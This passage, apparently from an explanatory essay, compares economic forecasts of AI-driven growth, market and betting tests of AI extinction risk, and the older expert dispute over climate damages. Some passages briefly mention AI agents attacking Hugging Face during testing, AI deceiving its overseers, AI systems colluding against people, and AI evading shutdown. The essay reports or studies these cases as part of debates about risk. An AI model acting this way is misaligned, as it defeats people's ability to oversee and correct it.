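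Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain this with "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. The key number in their model is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task means unlimited output overall. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the economy consists of two equally important halves, which work at speeds a and b. Then

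output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Suppose a task has two equal halves, done one after the other, and both start at a speed of 1, so output is 1. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, output rises to 1.82. If it makes that half 100 times as fast, output rises to 1.98. Output never passes 2, however fast the first half becomes, because the second half still runs at its original speed.

For tasks that make up a share s of all costs, the ceiling is

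(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which lowers the ceiling on GDP from automating half the economy to 1.35 times its current level. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so automating all of it with unlimited productivity would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. Automating half of all human work this way, which is about a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

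This formula assumes that people whose work AI takes over don't move to other work. If they all move to the other half of the economy, b doubles as well, and output can reach 4 instead of 2. Erdil and Besiroglu's version of the calculation allows for such moves, which is one reason they get much larger numbers. The table gives the upper limit on output under both assumptions, when all tasks are equally important at the start.

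| Share of tasks sped up without limit | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |

Growth depends heavily on whether people who lose their jobs can move into other work, such as a clerk becoming a nurse, though this is usually treated as a question of fairness. The annual growth rate also depends on how long the change takes. An economy that grows 100-fold in 18 years grows by about 30% a year, but the same increase over 50 years requires less than 10% a year.

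The two pairs of researchers also disagree about σ. Erdil and Besiroglu took a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from earlier studies and thought bottlenecks would block very large gains only if σ were below about a third. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is just below that threshold. The earlier studies mostly cannot resolve this disagreement because they measure how easily firms replace workers with machines, which can differ from how easily one task makes up for another.

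In Jones and Tonetti's full model, people can move between tasks, and automation speeds up research, which then speeds up automation. If machines keep improving relative to people at the pace seen across private business since 1950, US growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth had not accelerated. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

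Even this paper, then, does not rule out explosive growth, and mostly changes the estimate of when it would happen. The dates are uncertain because the faster run starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, well above actual US growth. Jones and Tonetti also measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound for how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

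### Whether old data can describe new machines

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI. Jones and Tonetti estimate its parameters from decades when machines could not do research, then use them to predict an economy where machines can. AI may make it easier to combine earlier discoveries or choose promising experiments. If so, the old estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find no longer applies.

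In the model, new ideas also improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because that would be most profitable. He would change the model to separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so that AI could improve itself, and to add a stock of digital workers that grows with investment. Slow-growing human labour would then limit growth less.

The computer-industry run partly addresses this because it assumes a sharp break in how fast machines improve, but it keeps the old estimate for research. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on almost the same estimate, so an AI that made research easier would bring explosive growth closer in both models. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and does not offer one. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks,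 provided automation advances fast enough, but how fast it will advance is in dispute.

### What the data show so far

AI Frontiers attributes the differences between forecasts to three disagreements that data can test: whether AI will master the work it now does badly, whether institutions will let firms use it, and whether it can automate innovation. In May 2026 it judged that the sceptics were "winning on points", but the evidence since then is more mixed.

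Acemoglu expects AI to add little on hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough, while Korinek thinks tasks vary continuously in difficulty and AI keeps mastering harder ones. Acemoglu's view implies that copywriters' pay should fall while nurses' pay holds up, whereas Korinek's implies that pay gaps between occupations should shrink as AI reaches harder work. AI Frontiers found no such shrinking in May, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in pay even in the most exposed jobs. The Census Bureau has asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over six months. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that in the latest round, which ended in February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest split almost evenly between more jobs and fewer.

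Firms are adopting AI faster than the sceptics' case would suggest. The share of US businesses telling the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then began asking about use in any part of the business, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Regulation and liability have not kept AI out of health care, which AI Frontiers had singled out as a test of whether they would hold it back. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that use there rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over the same period.

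Large firms are further ahead in adopting AI. A chart by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* shows that about 41% of those with 250 or more employees have adopted it. A year earlier, an investment firm's chart of the same survey had appeared to show adoption slowing at large companies.

However, a firm can count as an AI user while using it very little, and the share of firms that count depends on the survey question. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect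 on productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which works out to a few times Acemoglu's yearly figure but is nowhere near a boom.

The evidence on innovation has changed most. In May, AI Frontiers found that patents per researcher had not jumped and drug approvals had not become faster. It proposed watching for when research output starts to rise with spending on computing instead of with the number of researchers. Mathematics may be near that point, now that AI is proving famous conjectures. But proofs don't need clinical trials or factories, so we would expect bottlenecks to matter least in mathematics.

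If AI were already changing the economy, output per hour should be growing faster. In US businesses outside farming, it rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) had reported a first estimate of 3.6% in November, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence. Over the whole year, the rise was 2.4%. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle but barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. The improvement began before ChatGPT appeared, and AI can explain only part of it. Workers' share of output was 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947, which should matter more to Acemoglu than the productivity figure.

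These numbers fit the modest forecasts well. They are weaker evidence against the dramatic ones, because when tasks depend on each other, most of the gain comes as the last tasks are automated. If σ is 0.5 and all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it. Jones and Tonetti similarly find that, in their slower run, a future in which AI eventually does everything is indistinguishable for about 75 years from one in which it never does. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore evidence only for the undisputed point that AI does not yet do nearly everything.

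### The bet on 15% growth

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed to bet on whether AI will lead to very fast growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person, after inflation, is at least 15% higher in any quarter up to the end of 2033 than in the best quarter up to a year before. Measuring from the earlier peak prevents a win based only on a rebound from a recession. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

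MacAskill bet $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side with $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho bet $100,000 against each of them. In total, MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and the other side $240,000, with the amounts to be adjusted for inflation at payment. If MacAskill wins, Moll will choose a charity that works on AI safety or on reducing existential risk and send it the $40,000.

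At these odds, a bettor breaks even if the chance of fast growth is

60,000 / (60,000 + 240,000) = 20%

If both sides expect to come out ahead on the bet, MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher than 20% and Moll's side thinks it is lower. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* called this "a genuine and important disagreement" and sided with Moll.

The result of the bet depends a lot on its deadline. Even in Jones and Tonetti's faster run, growth is below 10% in 2033, so Moll would win. Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds cover the whole period to 2100, so someone could accept them and still take Moll's side. A win for Moll would therefore count heavily against people who expect a transformed economy within a few years, but much less against the theory behind explosive growth.

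### Danger without growth

It would also be weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The term "weak links" goes back to an economic theory named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Better engines would not have saved the shuttle. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks similarly slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited productivity in software would add about 2% to GDP, but the same skill used maliciously might do far more damage than that.

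A developer also has its own models before any customer does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing. Research inside AI companies is too small a part of the economy for its progress to show in national statistics. If a company employed 5,000 researchers at $1 million each a year, the total would be $5 billion, or less than 0.02% of US GDP. If AI made them all ten times as productive, the company's next model might be far more capable, but the gain wouldn't appear in national statistics until the company sold something based on it.

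Erdil and Besiroglu argue that if people insist on human teachers and therapists, this could hold down measured output even while military strength, energy use or chip production grew explosively.

Slow growth could be a sign of danger. If developers cannot make AI reliable, firms will not trust it with important decisions, and people will remain the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu think this might leave a quarter of tasks unautomated, which could be enough to prevent explosive growth if σ is low. GDP would then look normal even though nobody had learned to control the most capable AI systems.

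The economy could hardly grow by 30% a year unless AI did nearly all the work, and Growiec and Prettner think AI would have to make the main decisions as well. By then people would depend on it for almost everything, and correcting it would be much harder. Economists who expect slow growth may be right to doubt that growth this fast will happen soon. But to rank the danger of AI low, they also need an argument about what the most capable systems can do before most firms use them.

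## What counts as evidence of danger: models, markets, bets and forecasts

AI has never wiped out a human population, so people who disagree about the danger also disagree about what could count as evidence of it. Carlsmith and Bengio reason about how very capable machines would behave. Several economists want something they can check, such as a formal model, a market price or a bet.

### Cowen's demand for a model

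On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, Tyler Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world. As far as he could tell, nobody had built one in 20 years of discussion. People who worry about Covid or climate change have models that others can test against data, and he invited those who fear AI to build such models too. A forum thread, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, quotes him and collects some replies.

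One commenter built a small model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI becomes better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing it. He sent it to Cowen, and they agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence". Another thought any model would be a "pretense of knowledge", since nobody knows whether the technology will lead to AGI or what goals it would have. A third suggested Carlsmith's chain of probabilities but doubted Cowen would like it.

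Jones, Growiec and Prettner have since published formal models that include extinction by AI. These models take the probability of extinction as an input and calculate what to do about it, whereas Cowen wanted a model of how extinction would happen. A pandemic model is credible largely because earlier epidemics show how fast infections spread. Researchers have only just begun to collect similar data on how often AI agents deceive people and how often people catch them.

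Even a model without data can show that a story is inconsistent. In February 2026, a widely read essay by the research firm Citrini described AI layoffs that destroy consumer spending while output keeps growing. The economist Basil Halperin objected in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the income from that output has to go to someone, which is easy to miss when arguing in words. Stories about AI takeovers may contain similar mistakes, so Cowen's request for a model is reasonable, although the lack of one is not evidence that the danger is small.

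### The interest-rate test

Markets can be used to test for danger without a model of how AI would kill people. Halperin and fellow economists Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish proposed watching long-term real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. People who expect to be far richer in the future, or to be dead, have little reason to save today. They lend less, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

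The formula is the one economists use for the discount rate, with the yearly risk of extinction, δ, added as a separate term:

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

In the table, ρ is 1% and γ is 1. The first two rows come from an example in Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, and the other two apply the same formula to estimates of extinction risk.

| What investors expect | δ | g | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 0 | 2% | 3% |
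| Explosive growth | 0 | 30% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth, 10% risk of extinction per decade | about 1% | 2% | about 4% |
| Ordinary growth, 5% risk of extinction per century | about 0.05% | 2% | about 3.05% |

Some evidence supports both halves of the theory. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth. Nobody can measure how rates respond to the risk of extinction, but people save less when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

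Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless. Fast growth would raise profits, but it would also raise interest rates, and higher rates make future profits worth less today. The net effect on share prices could be positive or negative, as the three economists explain in the paper version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues calculated that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would add 6.5 percentage points to it, and a 50% chance by 2027 would add 13. In their data, real rates had never gone above 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was not close or investors were badly wrong.

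But as the table shows, extinction risks of the size that most AI researchers report would barely change real interest rates. A 5% risk over a century adds 0.05 points, too little to detect. Even Hubinger's 10% per decade adds only about one point, and real rates rose by twice that in 2022 alone, probably because of inflation, war and central banks. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon, but they count against fears of extinction mainly because most people who fear it also expect AI to transform the economy.

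### What rates have done since 2022

By 31 March 2026, the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, its highest in 20 to 25 years. Halperin said this was still far below what investors would demand if they believed "what the people in San Francisco believe". The rate probably rose further after that. In July, Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026) reported that US yields were climbing while expected inflation hardly changed. On 29 September the nominal 30-year yield passed 5.61%, a level last seen in 2002, according to The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026). If investors expected inflation of about 2.5%, the real rate was then a little above 3%, roughly double its level at the end of 2022. Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026) noted that yields fell somewhat in October.

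Heavy borrowing by companies to build data centres can raise interest rates even if nobody expects 30% growth, so the rise in rates doesn't by itself show that investors have started to believe in transformative AI. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise to bond sales by both AI companies and governments. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields hardly moved when investors sold AI shares in early November.

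Two studies looked at how bonds respond to news about AI. In one of them, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate, which is the real interest rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its changes over the three days around each major AI release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

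*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term bond yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. In the simplest economic model, this means investors reacted to good news about AI by expecting slower growth, or by thinking both extinction and limitless abundance less likely, which seems odd.

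Other explanations are that AI may enrich wealthy people who save most of their gains, which would push rates down, or that it may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell which explanation is right. If either of these two is right, progress in AI can lower rates even while investors expect faster growth, and the formula is a poor guide to small changes. Still, such effects seem unlikely to hide the 28 extra points that explosive growth would bring.

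### Cowen's challenge to the worried

Cowen also wants people who fear AI to back their views with their own money. The journalist Tom Chivers had replied that betting against shares would be a terrible idea, because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, and pointless if AI killed everyone. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen answered that a worried person can keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, and the ones he recommends are cheap because they pay out only if the market falls a long way. He thinks most AI disasters would include a period of alarm when the owner could cash in. Since few worried people buy such options, he suspects they don't really expect things to go so badly.

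In September 2026, Yglesias replied that people worried about AI safety mostly advise him to buy. They had told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or get a job at Anthropic, and some recommend options that pay out if the market rises sharply. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and might then kill everyone, and for an investor the first belief matters more. The opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He admitted it was "a little embarrassing" that their view was so hard to distinguish from optimism.

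Yglesias is right that fear of AI is a reason to buy AI shares, so a profit on Nvidia isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Cowen's options would test the belief that AI is dangerous more directly, but the incentive to buy them is weak. Suppose an option pays 20 times its price in a crash, which makes the price fair if the chance of a crash is 5% a year. Someone who also sees a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and thinks half of those disasters would start with a crash, would put the chance of a crash at 5.5%. For them, $10,000 of options is worth $11,000 on average. Sellers of options usually charge more than the fair price, which could easily wipe out that advantage. If the crash did come before extinction, the buyer might also have no time to spend the money.

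Strange Loop Canon's *If you think the world will end because of AI* starts close to Cowen's view but ends by accepting that people who expect extinction without warning have nothing to bet on. Those who expect warning signs could buy options or bet on higher interest rates, but they might run out of money before prices moved in their favor.

According to Chow and colleagues, Christiano wrote publicly that he was betting against 30-year government bonds. Chow and colleagues suggested betting against a fund of inflation-linked bonds that loses about 20% of its value for each percentage point that real rates rise. That trade would have gained about 23% before costs from the end of 2022 to March 2026. But if deficits drove rates up, the gain had nothing to do with AI.

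### Betting on the end of the world

The economist Bryan Caplan found a way to bet directly on extinction by having the optimist pay first. In 2017 he made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades. He announced a second, with Greg Colburn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). Caplan paid Colburn $250. If humans are still on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030, Colburn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation.

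In effect, Colburn has taken out a loan at more than 19% a year after inflation, which he won't have to repay if everyone is dead. Ignoring ordinary interest, he breaks even if the chance of extinction by 2030 is 50%. Someone who puts it at 10% would expect to pay back $450 for $250 and should refuse. Caplan says nobody else has tried to make this bet with him, but this suggests only that few people put the risk anywhere near 50%, which the surveys had already shown. But someone who thinks AI is perfectly safe might accept if they would otherwise borrow at a higher rate. A person might also accept just to make a point, since only $250 is at stake.

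Caplan adds that people who took their own pessimism seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to. That is a fair point about anyone nearly certain of doom by 2030. But a 1% yearly chance of never having to repay lowers the effective interest rate on a 7% loan only to about 6%, which is little reason to borrow massively.

The result won't settle much either. Suppose someone in 2026 thinks it equally likely that the risk of extinction by 2030 is 10% or zero. If humanity survives, their confidence that the risk was zero should rise only from 50% to about 53%. The growth bet between MacAskill and Moll is more informative, because both sides can be alive to see either result.

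### Being right about capabilities

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies were already earning at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

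These misses should make people trust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction by 2100 less, but how much less depends on the reasoning behind it. Suppose a superforecaster thought superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 3.8% chance of killing everyone if it did. If they now consider its arrival certain, their extinction estimate should rise tenfold, to 3.8%. But if they had reached the same 0.38% by giving superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving, becoming certain should raise their estimate only to about 0.48%.

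People who correctly expected fast progress have earned trust in their forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but much less in their forecasts of its effects. Some warnings about behaviour have also held up, such as Carlsmith's that AI systems might work together against people's wishes. He deserves credit for that, but nobody has a record of forecasting whether such failures will grow until people can no longer stop them. Amodei's warning about a botnet within 6 to 12 months is unusually close to a testable forecast, though he said only that it could happen.

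### What remains after discussion

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a long conversation that the Forecasting Research Institute organised in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all experts on the subject, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither group moved much towards the other, which suggests that they did not simply misunderstand each other.

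The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow a gap of more than 20 percentage points by only about one point. So most of the disagreement might remain even after fairly dramatic evidence before 2030.

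The groups were much closer about the distant future. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to the sceptics' figure, which covers more than extinction but suggests that many sceptics doubt the speed of the danger more than its existence. The worried group also gave more weight as evidence to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. There were only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the figures are weak evidence of what either profession as a whole believes.

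Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion from a much larger collection of arguments. They used language models to extract the reasoning about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show popular with AI researchers. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists, including people who had never spoken to each other, and to classify the points where their arguments conflict. The table leaves out disagreements about definitions, which were rare, and those that would disappear if the two sides settled a more basic disagreement.

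| What the two sides disagree about | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% |
| Current facts | 19% | 8% |
| Values | 11% | 7% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. On jobs, the main dispute is whether new kinds of work will replace the old ones, as they have before.

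Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objections to 196, so the extraction seems reliable. But the small share for values may mislead readers interested in priorities, because the comparison covers arguments about how dangerous AI is. People can answer that question without saying how much growth they would give up to make AI safer. For example, two guests could agree on a 5% chance of extinction and still disagree about a ten-year pause.

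## The earlier dispute over climate damage

Natural scientists and economists have disagreed for more than 30 years about how dangerous climate change is. This is the best-documented dispute of its kind because researchers have asked both professions the same survey questions.

### Nordhaus's survey

In the early 1990s William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, asked 22 people to estimate what global warming would cost the world economy. Eighteen answered in full and one in part. Ten of these 19 were economists, four were other social scientists and five were natural scientists or engineers. Eight of the economists worked mainly on subjects other than the environment.

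Nordhaus asked experts about three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. Each expert gave a best guess of the lost output and a bad-case loss that they thought had a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded. In *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) called both the range of answers and the difference between disciplines "enormous". Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, reprint the answers for the first and third scenarios from a 1993 draft.

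| Average loss of world output | 3°C by 2090, best guess | 3°C, bad case | 6°C by 2090, best guess | 6°C, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 22.0% | 38.5% | 65.0% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 31.8% |
| Others, mainly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 4.4% | 5.5% | 12.7% |

(Roughgarden and Schneider print 3.9% where the table has 5.5%, but the individual answers they list come to 5.5%.)

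The natural scientists' best guesses were seven to nine times as high as those of the mainstream group. Critics usually cite a much larger gap. Nordhaus himself wrote that the natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high. In an article that Willer (2023) submitted to Oregon's legislature, the economist Steve Keen reports that natural scientists estimated average losses of 12.3% at 3°C, while economists outside environmental economics estimated 0.4%.

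The draft answers make this hard to believe. The eight lowest best guesses in the whole list average 0.8%, so eight economists cannot have averaged 0.4%. The larger ratio probably describes the chance of a disaster, which the survey also asked about and defined as a lasting loss of at least a quarter of world output. In another passage, Nordhaus wrote that the eight economists saw about a thirtieth as much potential for "the calamitous outcome" as the natural scientists did. If this reading is right, the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of less than ten for the likely damage and about 30 for the chance of disaster.

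These are very few people to represent two professions. The natural scientists' averages seem to come from two respondents, who gave 5% and 21% for 3°C. Another scientist refused to give figures and wrote, "I marvel that economists are willing to make quantitative estimates". The environmental economists' average also depends heavily on one person, who answered 16.3%.

The respondents' comments explain the gap better than the averages. One economist thought human societies were so adaptable that the cost would be "essentially zero" in most of the scenarios. Another saw no value in the existence of species for its own sake: "I don't care about ants except for drugs". According to Nordhaus, one respondent suggested that economists know little about ecosystems and natural scientists know equally little about how well societies adapt.

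When Nordhaus later used the survey to test his own model, he left out the three highest and three lowest answers. According to Roughgarden and Schneider, this removed every natural scientist. They put all the answers back and drew damage estimates at random from the full range. The best carbon tax for 1995 then averaged $40 per ton of carbon instead of about $5. A third of the increase came from higher average damage, and most of the rest came from how the model responds to a few terrible outcomes.

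### How economists reached low figures

Economists turn warming into lost output with a damage function. Nordhaus's first one was

share of world output lost = 1.33% × (warming / 3)²

with warming in degrees Celsius. Doubling the warming quadruples the damage, so 6°C costs 5.3%. In a 2018 version the figure for 6°C was 7.9%, which is about four years of ordinary growth.

Nordhaus started his 1.33% estimate of climate damage with a list of industries. In 1991 he estimated that 3% of American output came from activities highly sensitive to climate, such as farming and forestry, and another 10% from moderately sensitive ones. He thought warming would hardly affect the other 87%, which included factories, shops, banks and government. The losses he could measure added up to 0.25% of national income. He raised this to 1% to account for everything he had left out, an adjustment he called "purely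 ad hoc", and then to 1.33% because poorer countries depend more on farming.

Other economists compared places that already have different climates. Florida is about 18°C warmer than North Dakota, yet their average incomes in 2000 were roughly $26,000 and $26,700. Treated as a forecast, this comparison implies that temperature matters little, and some studies of this kind found that moderate warming would make the world richer.

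Both methods produced a few estimates of damage at modest levels of warming, and economists then drew a smooth curve through them. That curve has no tipping points, where a little extra warming sets off a large, possibly irreversible change, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet.

### The objections and the replies

In *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), Keen, Lenton and colleagues criticize all three steps. They argue that the list of industries comes from confusing climate with weather. A roof protects a factory from the weather, but the factory still needs power, materials and workers who can survive outside. They cite research finding that with 5.5°C of warming, New York would have 55 days a year of heat and humidity that could kill a healthy person.

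Like Acemoglu's estimate of AI's benefits, the list is reliable only for small changes. Taken literally, it implies that losing all farming and forestry would reduce output by about 3%, but people would starve. The rest of the economy depends on food, so losing it would do far more harm than its share of output suggests.

Comparing places fails for a similar reason. Florida can buy grain from Iowa, but the planet as a whole has nowhere cooler to buy it from. States have had centuries to adapt to their present climates. Comparing them also cannot show the effects of temperatures that no inhabited place has yet had.

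Lenton's objection to the smooth curve is partly personal. In 2008 he and other climate scientists published a survey of tipping points, which Nordhaus cited as consistent with leaving them out. Nordhaus misread the survey as finding no critical tipping point within 300 years until warming reached at least 3°C. The 300 years was how long an ice sheet might take to melt once the process had started. Lenton and his colleagues had warned in the survey that several tipping points could be crossed this century and that "smooth projections" might give people a false sense of security.

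They are less fair in suggesting that economists ignored catastrophe. Nordhaus considered a shutdown of the Atlantic currents that keep western Europe mild, which he thought could cost 25% to 30% of world output. He put the probability at only 0.6% in a world 3°C warmer in 2090. Even so, he calculated that people would pay 1% of output to avoid this risk, which was about half of his total damage estimate. The disagreement was therefore largely about how likely a catastrophe was.

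Economists' main reply is that people adapt. The Cato Institute's *Cleaning our mess* (2022) favors economists' projections over those of the UN's climate panel because the economists include human responses to warming. Richard Tol, an economist who helped lead the panel's 2014 chapter on economic damage, points out that people thrive in very different climates. Asked about 10°C of warming, he replied, "We'd move indoors, much like the Saudis have." Adaptation surely reduces the damage from moderate warming, and some scientists may have underestimated it. But the Saudis rely on countries where people can still work outside for much of their food.

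Keen's own calculations are also shaky. He argues that world output would have fallen by about 85% if people had stopped adding carbon dioxide to the air in 2020, because fossil fuels supplied about 85% of energy. That estimates the cost of a sudden ban on fossil fuels, not the damage from warming. He also says that Nordhaus steadily lowered his damage estimates for 4°C of warming, from 7% of output in 1992 to 3.6% in 2018. But Nordhaus's original formula, as Roughgarden and Schneider give it, implies damage of only 2.4% at 4°C.

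Some of the sharpest criticism came from economists. Pindyck, an MIT economist, wrote that models like Nordhaus's create an impression of precision that is "illusory and misleading".

### How the gap narrowed

The first famous high estimate also came from an economist, Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006. The Stern Review estimated that unchecked warming would permanently reduce world output by at least 5%, and possibly by 20% or more if a wider range of risks was included. Stern thought preventing the worst would cost about 1% of output a year. Much of his disagreement with Nordhaus was about the discount rate rather than the climate.

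Pindyck surveyed experts again, on a much larger scale, for *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018). In spring 2016 he wrote to 6,833 people who had published highly cited research on climate change and its effects. He asked how likely climate change was to cut world output by various amounts within 50 years if governments did nothing more. About 1,000 replied, and he could use 534 of the responses.

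He used the answers to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by each extra ton of carbon dioxide:

social cost of carbon = value today of the losses avoided / tons of emissions avoided

Both values refer to a cut in emissions large enough to rule out a loss of 20% or more. Pindyck calculated a figure for each person and also pooled the answers within each profession. Pooling requires a probability curve. The curve can be thin-tailed, so that the probability drops quickly as losses become more extreme, or fat-tailed, so that extreme losses stay fairly likely.

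| | Economists | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely loss of output in 2066 | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Most likely loss of output in 2150 | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Social cost of carbon, average of individual figures | $174 | $316 |
| Social cost of carbon, pooled, thin-tailed curve | $149 | $200 |
| Social cost of carbon, pooled, fat-tailed curve | $348 | $270 |

The official American figure at the time was about $40. Both professions' estimates were far above it, and they differed from each other by less than a factor of two on the individual figures. With a fat-tailed curve, the order of the two professions reversed. Estimates varied much more within each profession than between them, as they do in Karger and colleagues' survey on AI. About a third of the individual figures were below $100, and a few were above $1,000.

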